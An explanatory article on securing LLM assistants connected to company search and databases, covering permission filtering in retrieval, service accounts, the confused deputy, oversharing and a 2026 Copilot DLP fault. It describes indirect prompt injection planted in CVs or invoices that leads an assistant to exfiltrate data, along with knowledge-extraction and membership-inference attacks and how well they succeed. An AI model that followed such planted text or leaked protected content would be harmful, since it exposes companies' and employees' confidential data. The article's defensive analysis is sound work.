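# Safety controls for language models inside databases and company search

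## What does it mean to put a language model inside a database or company search?

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. After training on enough writing, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code, but it has no information about a particular company's contracts, emails or payroll. Companies therefore connect models to the document collections their staff search and to databases, which store tables of rows and columns and accept queries in a language called SQL. The resulting feature, called an *assistant*, uses the company's data to answer questions asked in plain language.

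Most companies don't want every employee to read everything, and databases and search engines could restrict access long before language models were added to them. An assistant puts another program between the employee and the data. Its safety depends largely on whose permissions that program uses to fetch data, and on who else can influence how it uses them.

### Four arrangements

For documents the usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): fetch the relevant passages first, then give them to the model together with the question. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the method to a research team at Facebook in 2020 and describe how it works. Software cuts each document into passages and converts every passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that stands for the passage's meaning. The stored embeddings make up an *index*,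 the prepared copy of the content that the search engine looks through. When a question arrives, the software converts it into an embedding too and ranks the passages by closeness. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

where q is the question and p the passage. A value near 1 means that the two lists point in almost the same direction. A finer ranking then picks the best few passages, the software pastes them and the question into one *prompt* (the text that the model receives), and the model writes an answer. The formula takes in a question and a passage and nothing about the person asking, so any respect for permissions has to come from elsewhere in the system.

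Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way over a company's emails, chats and files. Microsoft says it builds a single index for the whole organisation from text files in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, and shows results only to users who already have access to the files. In Microsoft's example, a user searches for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also matches "elated" and "amazed", because embeddings place related words near one another.

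Text-to-SQL does a similar job for tables. In Genie Agents, a product of the data company Databricks, someone who knows the data first attaches the relevant tables and adds descriptions and example queries. When a user asks a question, the software selects the table names, column descriptions and sample values that look relevant, and the model turns the question into an SQL query. The database runs the query, and the user gets the query and a table of results, according to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*. The model sees little of the data itself and writes the query mostly from descriptions.

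A model can also be called from inside a query. A person writes SQL that calls the model much as it would call a function that rounds a number. Google's BigQuery database has such a function, AI.GENERATE. An example in Google Cloud's *The AI.GENERATE function* joins a short instruction to the body of each news article in a table, sends the combined text to one of Google's Gemini models, and returns a one-sentence summary for every row. Another example sorts consumer complaints by type. It puts the text of each complaint directly into the prompt, so whoever wrote the complaint also wrote part of the model's input.

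The fourth arrangement, the *data agent*, combines the others. It plans steps and runs queries or other tools by itself. Snowflake, another data company, sells one as Cortex Agents, and its release note *Nov 04, 2025* (2025) announced the end of the product's preview period. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents* describes a loop of planning, using tools, and reflecting on the results. If a user asks how the contract terms of two suppliers differ, the agent can split the request in two, search the documents for each supplier, generate SQL for any figures it needs, and then answer or repeat the loop. Its tools can also include Python code, a company's own procedures, web search, and connections to outside services such as Salesforce. Most of these run inside Snowflake, but web search and the outside connections send requests over the public internet.

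Product names are a poor guide to which arrangement a company has bought, because what an installation can reach depends on its configuration. Genie Agents, for example, answers a simple question with one query, but its "Agent mode" runs several and can read files or connect to Google Drive and Slack if its builder allows that.

### Ana and her permissions

Ana, an invented employee, helps plan pay in her company's northern region. The company's search index covers 1,000 documents, and she is allowed to read 200 of them. The company's database has a salary table for all regions, but she is allowed to see only the northern rows.

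Each of the 1,000 documents has an *access control list*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines this as a mechanism that enumerates who may access a resource and, in one version of the definition, what kind of access each of them has. Ana is on 200 of these lists, by name or through a group, so she can access those 200 documents.

Maintaining access lists person by person becomes a lot of work as staff come and go. Under *role-based access control* (RBAC), the company grants permissions to roles, such as "analyst", and then assigns people to those roles. Roles can inherit permissions from one another, as NIST notes, so Ana's role as regional pay planner might include every permission of the ordinary employee role.

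A role with permission to read the salary table normally gives access to all of it, but Ana needs only part. *Row-level security* is a database rule that hides the rows each user isn't allowed to see. Microsoft describes the effect as equivalent to adding a condition to every query, and gives the example of a hospital whose nurses see only their own patients' rows. In its demonstration, a manager and two sales representatives all have permission to read a table of six orders. The manager sees all six rows, but each representative sees only three until the rule is turned off.

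### Two questions, step by step

Suppose that Ana asks her company's assistant what it pays staff who relocate. The answer lies in a document, and her question takes this route:

1. Before Ana types anything, software copies the company's documents into the index. *Possible check:* the company can keep a sensitive site out of the index altogether, and the software can store each document's access control list beside its passages.
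2. Ana signs in and asks. *Possible check:* the system can confirm that this is Ana, on a device that the company accepts, and that she may use the assistant. Copilot applies whatever sign-in and device rules the company has already set, according to Microsoft.
3. The software searches for passages close to her question. *Possible check:* it can restrict the search to her 200 documents, or discard results from the other 800.
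4. The software assembles the prompt. *Possible check:* it can compare each chosen passage with Ana's permissions as they stand at that moment. After this the model has the text.
5. The model writes an answer. *Possible check:* a filter can inspect the wording before Ana sees it, although a forbidden figure inside a fluent sentence no longer has its document's label attached.
6. Ana clicks on a cited source. *Possible check:* the document store can consult the access control list again. By then she has read the summary.

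The checks during search and prompt assembly matter most, because once a passage is in the index, only they can keep it from the model when the user may not see it. If results were ranked without regard to permissions, and relevant passages were spread evenly over the 1,000 documents, about eight in ten results would come from documents closed to Ana. Microsoft states that Copilot, when its access to work data is switched on, can draw only on work content the user may already see. Companies build this filter differently, and it can fail in different ways.

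Now suppose that Ana asks what an engineer earns on average. This time the answer lies in the salary table.

1. Ana opens the assistant. *Possible check:* she may or may not have the right to use it. In Snowflake every user can call the AI features by default, until an administrator withdraws that right, but each agent also needs a grant of its own.
2. The software gathers table names, column descriptions and sample values for the model. *Possible check:* it can leave out tables that lie outside the assistant's job. Genie Agents does not query a table that nobody has attached, even if its instructions mention that table, as Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent* specifies.
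3. The model writes a query, say `SELECT AVG(salary) FROM salaries WHERE job = 'engineer'`. *Possible check:* software can examine the query before it runs and reject one that changes data or touches a forbidden table. Databricks limits generated queries to reading.
4. The database runs the query. *Possible check:* it can test whether the login behind the query may read the table, and then apply row-level security. For Ana the rule has the same effect as adding `AND region = 'North'`.
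5. The result returns to the assistant, which puts it into words. *Possible check:* a filter can mask or withhold values.

The query has no condition on region and needs none, because row-level security already filters the rows. But the database doesn't tell the application that it has removed any, so the assistant may present the northern average as the average for the whole company. That would give Ana a wrong answer, though it wouldn't expose other regions' data to her.

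### Whose login reaches the data?

All of this works only if the database can tell that the query is Ana's, and often it cannot. Many applications sign in with a *service account*, a login that belongs to the application rather than to a person. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that an application signed in this way can reach everything the account can reach. If the assistant's account can read all salaries, row-level security will check that account's permissions instead of Ana's and return the salaries for every region.

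Service accounts are convenient, but Google Cloud warns that they often have wider access than other accounts, that they gain more as developers add features, and that people forget to revoke access an application no longer needs. If several applications share one account, the log shows the account's name but not which application acted.

The alternative is *identity propagation*, which means passing the real user's identity through the application to the database. In Oracle's version, each SQL request carries a signed token identifying Ana, and the database checks the token before deciding what to return. Oracle sells this product, but its argument does not depend on it. An agent that writes its own SQL over a shared, powerful connection can run anything the connection permits, and rules in the surrounding application cannot stop a query that bypasses them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business,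 has a comparable mechanism. Its *Trusted identity propagation overview* describes adding information about the requesting user to a role so that other services can base their decisions on it.

Real products mix the two. Genie Agents uses its builder's login for computing power, so Ana needs no rights over the machines, but it checks data access using her own identity. The permissions stay in Unity Catalog, the Databricks permission system. According to Microsoft's *Explain how Unity Catalog governs Genie answers across surfaces*, the system applies them at every query instead of copying them into the assistant. This is an advantage over any document index that stores copies of access control lists, since a copy can become outdated.

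Snowflake's agents also use the roles of the person who calls them, and that person needs rights to each tool's data as well as to the agent. But a company can give the agent a custom tool built as a stored procedure, and Snowflake's *Access control and authentication* notes that such a procedure may run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. One such tool can reintroduce the broad-access login that the rest of the design avoids.

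An agent can also have fewer rights than its user. Snowflake's *Agent identity* distinguishes delegated agents, which act for a user, from autonomous agents, which have their own identity. It also describes a ceiling that an administrator can place on a session's rights while an agent is active. The agent then has only those of the user's rights that fall within the ceiling. For example, Ana might be able to correct a salary by hand, while her assistant can only read it.

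### The confused deputy

In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program with wide access rights that someone with fewer rights leads into using them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a company that rented out time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing records.

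Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not keep them apart. The code was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission. An assistant with its own access to the southern salaries is in the same position as the compiler with access to the billing file. Identity propagation addresses this problem by giving the assistant only Ana's rights, so she cannot get additional data by misleading it.

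Language models make the old problem harder because so many people can supply the misleading words. *Prompt injection* is the use of text to make a model depart from the instructions of the people who built or are using the system. An attacker can type the text into the assistant (direct injection) or plant it in content that the model will read while doing someone else's task (indirect injection). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The recruiter's model then follows that instruction instead of scoring the CV. The article calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they have no firm boundary between instructions and data.

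Identity propagation helps less against indirect prompt injection. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice that is among Ana's 200 documents. The assistant retrieves the invoice and queries the salary table with Ana's rights, so every permission check succeeds. The supplier has no login but may still be able to control how the assistant uses those rights. To get the northern salaries out of the company, the supplier then needs only an *outbound channel*, such as a link or a loaded image.

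An assistant can therefore fail Ana's company in three ways. Retrieval can put passages from the 800 closed documents into her answers. A generated query can return salaries from other regions. Stored content can also redirect the model, which puts even the data Ana is allowed to see at risk.

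## How does company search keep readers to the documents they may see?

A similarity search ranks passages without regard to who is asking, so without a permission check it can return documents the reader isn't allowed to see. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) measured this in a system shared by *tenants*, meaning customers or departments whose data should stay separate. Without a check, retrieval leaked another tenant's data in 98% to 100% of probes.

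Deciding where to put a permission check is harder than adding one, because its position affects how much a reader can find and how much they could see if the check failed.

### Before the search or after it

If the software filters first, it finds which documents Ana may read and ranks only passages from those 200. Closed passages take up no places in the results, so she gets ten results whenever ten useful ones exist among the documents open to her. The index has to store permission data with every passage, in a form the search engine can check quickly. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested such a filter on three collections: 1,000 invented company documents, 50,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, and 887 sections of annual reports from 20 companies. The filter let no closed passages through in any of them.

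Filtering after the search is easier to add to an existing search engine. The software searches everything, takes the ten closest passages and removes those that Ana may not read. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to a system for managing permissions, describes two ways to filter. The software can check the passages one at a time, or it can fetch the full list of documents that Ana may read and keep only passages from those documents.

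The trouble is that most of the ten disappear. Ana can read 20% of the documents, so on average 10 × 0.2 = 2 results survive. If a passage's rank has nothing to do with whether she may read it, the chance that none survives is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. Roughly one question in nine then gets no source at all, even if a document open to her would have answered it. Fetching 50 candidates raises the average to ten and makes an empty result very rare (about 1 in 70,000), at the price of 50 permission checks.

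Late filtering does worse on real collections than the formula predicts, because closed documents cluster by subject. A question about pay may bring up fifty HR files that Ana can't open before the first one she can. Late filtering therefore tends to work worst on the subjects a company restricts most.

Filtering after the search is also less safe. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites work by Rohith Namboothiri in which this arrangement exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. The figure presumably counts passages that the search fetched before the filter removed them, since a working filter keeps them from the model. Even so, on almost every question the application handles text that the reader is not allowed to see. For Ana, the chance that all ten fetched passages are open to her is about one in ten million.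 One bug in the filter or one careless log entry is enough to release the passages that are closed to her.

A company can avoid both problems by building a separate index for each group. A search of the sales index can't return a payroll document, because the index contains none. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) surveys security in a standard for connecting models to tools and data. It reports that Amazon's guidance for shared RAG systems recommends either separate indexes or namespace filters, which limit a query to one section of a common index.

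*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) describes a test of strict separation, in which each department's model and documents were kept in a separate container. No attack prompt extracted another department's data. But some attacks on the surrounding infrastructure succeeded. The defences had a success rate of 92% over 55 such attempts, and misconfigured credentials remained a risk.

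Separate indexes suit a software firm whose customers share nothing with one another, but they suit Ana's employer badly. Ana has access to her 200 documents through several groups, and sometimes because she was granted it by name. If three groups may read a document, either it has to be stored in three indexes, or the software has to search several indexes and merge the rankings. Every extra copy must also be updated when somebody edits the document or withdraws access.

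### What the isolation tests measured

A filter can run in the application or in the database engine. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared the two in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. In the first design, the software searched the embeddings, looked up each document's details in a second table, and merged and filtered the results in application code. In the second, one SQL query ranked the documents by similarity and applied the conditions on tenant, date and permission. Over 1,000 queries, the first design leaked in 0.2% of cases and the second in none.

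Chance could easily produce this difference of two leaks versus zero. Budigi and Sirigiri also simulated the filter bugs that caused the leaks, so the rate depends on the bugs they chose and is not an estimate of how often real applications leak.

The better argument for the database engine is that if it withholds a row, the application never receives that row and can't mishandle it. But this works only if the condition that filters rows is always applied. Budigi and Sirigiri's example query names the tenant in an ordinary `WHERE` clause, which a developer can forget to include. Row-level security avoids this problem by having the engine apply the condition automatically.

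A single permission check may not be enough if the software fetches documents in more than one way. Some search systems add a *knowledge graph*, a network that links documents through the people, companies and systems they mention. After the similarity search, the software follows these links to collect related material. In one of Thornton's examples, an engineer asks what a login service depends on, and the similarity search returns documents she may read. But the graph connects the login service to a supplier, and the supplier to another tenant's confidential incident reports, which the software then adds to the prompt.

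Such a system can leak without being attacked. On the invented company documents, 334 of Thornton's 350 ordinary queries retrieved unauthorised material, on average about 16 items out of 110. The rate was 139 in 200 for the Enron emails and 17 in 200 for the annual reports, where fewer names link one group's documents to another's. These leaks occurred even though the system's similarity filter leaked nothing by itself.

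Thornton fixed this by checking permissions again on everything the graph contributed. Leakage fell to zero in all three collections, and the check added less than a millisecond of delay. But it also made the search less useful, because it removed every entry for a person or company, none of which belonged to a particular tenant. The average number of permitted items fell from 94 to 56. Thornton accepts the criticism that this effectively switches off that part of the graph, and suggests a finer rule that would record which tenants' documents mention each name.

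These checks rely on accurate labels. To test the effect of errors, Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of the graph's entries, and leakage stayed at zero. This result offers limited reassurance because the tenant labels did most of the filtering, and the test left them unchanged. Liu and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are wrong, but that result does not appear in the February 2026 version of Thornton's paper.

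Most of the evidence in this area also comes from people who tested their own designs. Liu and colleagues had some concern about the independence of 109 of the 118 studies they reviewed.

### How a sound filter goes wrong

A filter that runs before the search usually relies on a copy of the access control lists, which can be out of date. In the split design that Budigi and Sirigiri tested, the embeddings lagged behind the other records by an average of 3.54 milliseconds. The single-query design had no lag because one transaction updated both. Those tables were in the same database, however, and a company index that copies permissions from a separate document store once a night can be wrong for most of a day. If HR removes Ana from a folder on Monday morning, the filter will still give her the folder's contents until the next copy.

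Ana is more likely to report the opposite error, in which she can't find a document that somebody has just shared with her. She has little reason to report seeing a document that she shouldn't have seen.

Storing group names in the index and looking up Ana's groups when she asks her question partly fixes this. If she leaves a group, the change takes effect at once, but a change to a document's own access list does not. A fuller remedy is to check permissions twice. The software first filters using the copied permissions, so that the ranking is good, and then checks the few chosen passages against the document store's current permissions before it assembles the prompt. Checking ten passages takes ten lookups, however large the index is.

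**Lost labels.** Each passage in the index needs a label that copies its document's permissions, but a conversion tool or a hurried import can drop the label. A *fail-open* system shows unlabelled passages to everyone, while a *fail-closed* system shows them to nobody.

Liu and colleagues tested the first case with 192 documents. Filtering before retrieval blocked the forbidden documents when the labels were complete. With 12.5% of labels missing and a fail-open rule, word-for-word copying of protected text returned at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. In Ana's company, 12.5% of the 800 closed documents would be 100 documents with missing labels. Failing closed is safer, but it hides documents from people who need them, so the company also has to fill in the missing labels.

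**Owner's rights.** A search service may run with the rights of whoever built it, as Snowflake's stored procedures can. Okta's *Agentic RAG architecture* describes a similar problem with service accounts. If several agents share one account, each has every permission that any of them needs.

In company search, permission to use the service can replace permission to read the documents. Suppose an HR analyst builds a search service over HR's policy folder and lets Ana use it. This is harmless while the service indexes only policies. If a colleague later adds disciplinary records to the index, everyone who can use the service can search them, even though nobody has changed any user's permissions.

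**Shared caches.** Model calls cost money, so some systems save answers and reuse them. Suppose a director asks about next year's pay budget and the system saves the answer under the wording of the question. When Ana asks the same question, the system returns the director's answer without searching, so the search filter doesn't run.

*Systematization of Knowledge* recommends keeping each tenant's state separate and mentions frameworks that attach a tenant tag to saved entries. It also describes experiments in which researchers recovered large portions of other users' queries from a shared system. A tenant tag keeps one company's answers from reaching another company, but it can't separate Ana's answers from the director's because they work for the same company. Their cache must also separate entries by permission, so it can reuse fewer answers and saves less money.

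### Can a model judge who may read what?

Exact rules depend on lists and labels that people forget to update. One alternative is to have a language model judge whether the question and the text suit the user's role. In *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025), an administrator describes each role in plain language, and a model uses that description to screen both the user's questions and the system's answers.

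The test used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons because real company data is hard to publish. Each spell has tags for the character classes that can use it, and the classes stood in for job roles. A wizard who asks about a cleric's healing spell is like a sales representative who asks about payroll. Of the 389 test questions, the system was supposed to block 261.

With the best of four small models, ARBITER made the right decision 85% of the time. A conventional filter, which matched the user's role against each spell's tags and used the same model to write answers, reached 91%. Nearly all of the difference came from forbidden questions that ARBITER let through. ARBITER caught 91% of the forbidden questions and missed roughly 23, while the conventional filter caught 98% and missed roughly 5. ARBITER wrongly blocked around 35 permitted questions, and the conventional filter around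 32.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the conventional filter. It leaked when the model received no retrieved text but answered anyway, using what it had learned about the game in training. A model is unlikely to have learned the unpublished salaries at Ana's company from its training.

The learned filter is more likely to fail when someone can reword a question and try again. If it misses 9% of forbidden questions, and each rewording has an independent chance of getting past it, at least one of five rewordings gets through about 38% of the time. Rewordings of one question are not fully independent, so the true figure could be lower, or higher for someone who learns from each refusal. A rule that checks Ana's identity against a list gives the same result however she phrases the question.

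In *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to screen questions from engineers in the Korean car industry. The model classifies questions as safe or unsafe to send to an outside company's language model, but doesn't control who may read a document. Its *recall*, the share of sensitive questions it caught, was 99.01% when the questions named a project, but 74.35% on a mixed set that also included sensitive questions without project names.

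The filter did much worse on the harder questions than the mixed figure suggests. The test had 101 sensitive questions with a project name and 90 without, so the two rates imply that the filter caught only about 42 of the 90. A human expert's recall on the mixed set was 76.44%, hardly better than the filter's. The text of a question often doesn't contain enough information to settle whether it is confidential. Similarly, the text of a memo may not show whether Ana is allowed to read it, because that depends on a decision somebody in the company made.

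Stronger models do better when the relevant facts are available. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents work out what they may access before they act. On 12 tasks that restricted access, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 86.1% of the time unaided and 100% of the time with a general checklist. The checklist removed nearly all of the premature reading, which suggests that the model could apply the rule but didn't always do so soon enough. With only 12 tasks, the unaided rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.7% to 100%. But an agent that opens forbidden files even occasionally is a poor substitute for a document store that blocks access to them.

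*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) sensibly argues that permission decisions should be deterministic and made outside the model, while models can help people write and review the rules. For example, a learned filter could search folders open to the whole company for passages that look like salary tables, and send them to a person who can correct the permissions. If the filter missed a table, no one would gain access they didn't already have. If the filter were the only barrier, missing a table would expose it to employees who shouldn't see it.

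### When the permissions themselves are too wide

Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. How well this protects documents depends on how well the company has set those permissions.

*Oversharing* means giving data wider permissions than its owner intended. For example, someone may share a folder with the whole company because that is quicker than naming eight people, or a project's site may stay open after the project ends. Such files can remain unread for years because hardly anyone knows where they are or what to search for.

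An assistant removes that accidental protection. If Ana asks whether her team's jobs are secure, a search by meaning may find a file about "planned headcount reductions" that shares no important word with her question. The file passes the permission check because the company did give her access to it. Filtering earlier or more exactly won't help, because the permission itself is wrong.

The direct remedy is to correct the permissions, but a large company may have millions of files and no record of who each owner meant to have access. In the meantime, the company can reduce the exposure by labeling individual items and limiting what the assistant can search.

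A *sensitivity label* is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email. The tag restricts access only when other software acts on it, for example by encrypting the file and granting separate rights over its contents. According to Microsoft documentation published by 2024, one of these rights, EXTRACT, covers copying content out of the file, and Copilot respects it. Without this right, Ana might still be able to read a document, but Copilot couldn't use its text in an answer.

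An administrator can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing items with a given label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes such a rule for emails, Office documents and PDFs. In a test, its author sent a confidential message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The reply protected the text but confirmed that a message about the project existed.

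Labels help only with the items that carry them, and products apply them differently, so an employee who sees "Confidential" at the top of a file can't tell whether an assistant can use it. According to the 2024 documentation, Copilot doesn't return emails encrypted with S/MIME, a separate email standard, and it can't read a password-protected document unless the user already has it open in the same application. In other cases, content remains available. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* notes limits on labels and encryption for some outside data that reaches Copilot through agents and connectors. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft documentation for a label setting that excluded content from Copilot in certain Office applications but left it available in Teams and Copilot Chat.

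### The confidential-email fault

In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails with a confidential label even where an administrator had set a DLP rule to exclude them. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros. In a service advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by 24 February.

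OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, describes unauthorised processing that led to privacy breaches. Microsoft gave a narrower account. Its spokesperson told ITPro, for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the user had written the messages and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. In a longer statement to the BBC, which GMX carried, Microsoft conceded that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience" and said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for its enterprise customers.

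The access control lists worked, but the additional rule about labels failed. This supports Microsoft on the narrow point. If Ana asks Copilot about her own drafts and sent messages, the summary contains nothing she couldn't already read in her mailbox.

But the company had written that rule to keep certain text away from the assistant, even when the user was entitled to read it. Collab365 reports that Copilot's activity history includes prompts and responses, so a summary puts the confidential content in a second place. The user can also paste the summary into a document that has no label. Microsoft's statement that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" is hard to accept in full, because the policies were still in place but had no effect on two folders.

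The fault was also easy to test for. Sent Items normally keeps a copy of every confidential email an employee sends, and Office365ITPros points out that checking this folder before release should have been an obvious step. A customer can repeat the Project Bunny test with a harmless message in each folder, and run it again after updates, without knowing anything about Microsoft's code.

Office365ITPros recommends combining the DLP rule with Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. The setting helps against oversharing because an administrator can hide a whole site without waiting for people to label its files. But it doesn't correct the permissions, so an employee with a link to an overshared file can still open it. Hiding a site also makes Copilot less useful to people who work with that site's documents every day. The setting applies to SharePoint,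 so it would not have protected the emails in Sent Items and Drafts.

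## What can leak to someone who is allowed to search?

A permission filter determines which documents can contribute to Ana's answers, but not how much of a document an answer reveals. This rarely matters for her own 200 documents, because she can read them anyway. But companies also let people ask questions about material they aren't supposed to read in full. Suppose HR indexes forty exit interviews so that planners can ask why people leave. Ana may ask for the common themes, but she shouldn't learn what one former colleague said about a manager.

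In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such content *protected knowledge*, meaning that it may support an answer but nobody should learn more from it than a policy permits. A retrieval filter can't enforce that policy, because Ana has permission to search the interviews. Only 16 of the 118 defence studies that Liu and colleagues surveyed considered an attacker who was an authorised user.

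*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that few specify which kind of leak they guard against. Three kinds need separate treatment because they require different access and different defences. An answer can repeat text it should only have summarised. It can also show whether a particular document is in the index. And someone who obtains the stored embeddings may be able to turn them back into text.

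### Answers that repeat their sources

In a *knowledge-extraction attack*, the attacker needs only the right to ask questions and read the answers, as Ana has. They may know the general subject of the documents but not the contents. Researchers measure success by how much wording the answers copy from the documents or by how many of the documents' facts they contain, and the two measures can give very different results.

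An early study, *The Good and the Bad* by Zeng and colleagues (2024), tried to reduce copying by discarding passages that weren't close enough to the question. Copying fell, but the answers got worse. According to Liu and colleagues, a score for overlap with reference answers dropped from 0.39 to 0.13.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences on medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries. Five of the attacks told the model to reproduce what it had retrieved, and a second model that screened incoming questions stopped most of these. The sixth attack used ordinary-looking questions about the subject, which the screening model let through because their wording didn't show what the attacker wanted. These questions mostly produced paraphrases,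 so they exposed less of the original wording.

Requiring a minimum similarity between question and passage had a similar weakness. Qi and colleagues measured the distinct documents an attack reached as a share of everything it retrieved, including repeats. With the minimum in place, this share fell from 60.9% to 24.0% for the attack that did best without defences, but rose from 24.5% to 31.3% for the ordinary-looking questions. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that more documents leaked, because the minimum also reduces the total retrieved. A minimum high enough to stop nearly every attack also made the system miss many documents that ordinary users needed.

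The benchmark used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and two small open models, all from 2024, so its exact rates may not hold for current systems. The OpenAI models repeated more of the retrieved text when told to. Qi and colleagues attribute this to those models being better at following instructions, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

A more direct defence is to limit quotation. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blacks out any run of eight words or word pieces that matches a protected document. The filter eliminated copied runs of twenty, which appeared in 64.1% to 89.1% of ordinary cases without it. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using the model Qwen3-8B. The figure after one question was 3.3%, so a single-question test would have made the filter seem much more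 effective than it was.

The reason is that rewording a fact still reveals it. If a colleague left because a manager shouted at him in March, Ana learns this however the sentence is worded. Telling the model to summarise in its own words didn't measurably help either. On Qwen3-8B, it changed the recovery of facts by −0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −8.3 to 7.5, but the automatic measure caught only about half of what human judges counted as recovered.

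Quotation limits therefore suit content valued for its wording, such as a licensed handbook, but they protect the exit interviews poorly. HR would do better to summarize the themes once, have someone check the summary for identifiable people, and index the summary instead of the interviews.

### Is this document in the index?

*Membership inference* means working out whether a given document is in the index. The attacker already has the document, or a good guess at its text, and sees only the system's answers. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical chatbot that draws on patient records. An attacker who confirms that someone's record is in the index learns that the person is a patient, even if the chatbot never quotes the record.

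At Ana's company, an employee who has an unsigned redundancy plan might want to know whether it is genuine. If the permission filter keeps the plan out of that employee's searches, the plan can't affect the answers, so the employee can't use them to check. The risk arises when people can search documents they aren't allowed to read, as with the exit interviews or a chatbot open to customers.

An attack of this kind gives each document a score, and researchers usually report the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen document from the index scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues published one of the first attacks, *Generating Is Believing*, in 2024. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) retested it against Microsoft's Phi-4 model and found an AUC between 0.60 and 0.72.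 The 2024 attack relied on a fixed template, and a detector built on GPT-4 flagged 77% to 98% of its questions.

Nguyen and colleagues' own attack asks five natural questions per document and checks whether the document supports the claims in the answers. They tested it on four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using three public collections of medical and scientific texts, each with 1,000 documents inside the index and 1,000 outside. The AUC for telling the two groups apart ranged from 0.757, with the smallest model, to 0.991. When they switched retrieval off, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, confirming that the signal came from the retrieved documents. The attack cost at most about 0.02 US cents per document.

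In its best setting, the attack found 90.6% of the indexed documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If someone tested 10,000 documents at random and only 100 were in the index, the attack would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag 99, so about half of the flagged documents would not be in the index. The attack is much more useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect that a particular document is there.

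**Hiding the closest match.** Choi and colleagues designed a defence called Mirabel around the observation that attack questions tend to be unusually close to one document. It flags a question if its highest similarity to any document exceeds

τ = μ + σ(√(2 ln n) + c / √(2 ln n)),

where n is the number of documents, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the question's similarity to all the other documents, and c is about 2.97 for a 5% false-alarm rate. With 1,000 documents the threshold lies about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. When a question crosses it, the system removes the closest document and answers from the rest, so the answer resembles one from an index that never held the document.

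An attack that asked thirty ordinary-looking questions per document averaged about 85% accuracy. Mirabel cut that to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell only from 27.2% to 25.3% on one test and from 73.0% to 70.0% on another.

Nguyen and colleagues found a much bigger drawback on a collection of scientific papers. There the detector flagged 99.1% of their attack questions but also 88.1% of ordinary ones, because a genuine question is often about one particular document. For example, the answer to Ana's question about relocation pay is in a single policy, which Mirabel might hide. Choi and colleagues measured answer quality on Wikipedia, where another passage often repeats the missing fact, so the small losses they found may not carry over to company search.

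### What differential privacy promises and costs

*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical limit on membership inference, whatever method the attacker uses. Let D and D′ be two indexes that differ by one document, and let M be the system that answers questions, with some randomness built in. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

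and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The parameter ε, often called the *privacy budget*, limits how much the presence of one document can change the probability of any answer. The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for the limit to fail.

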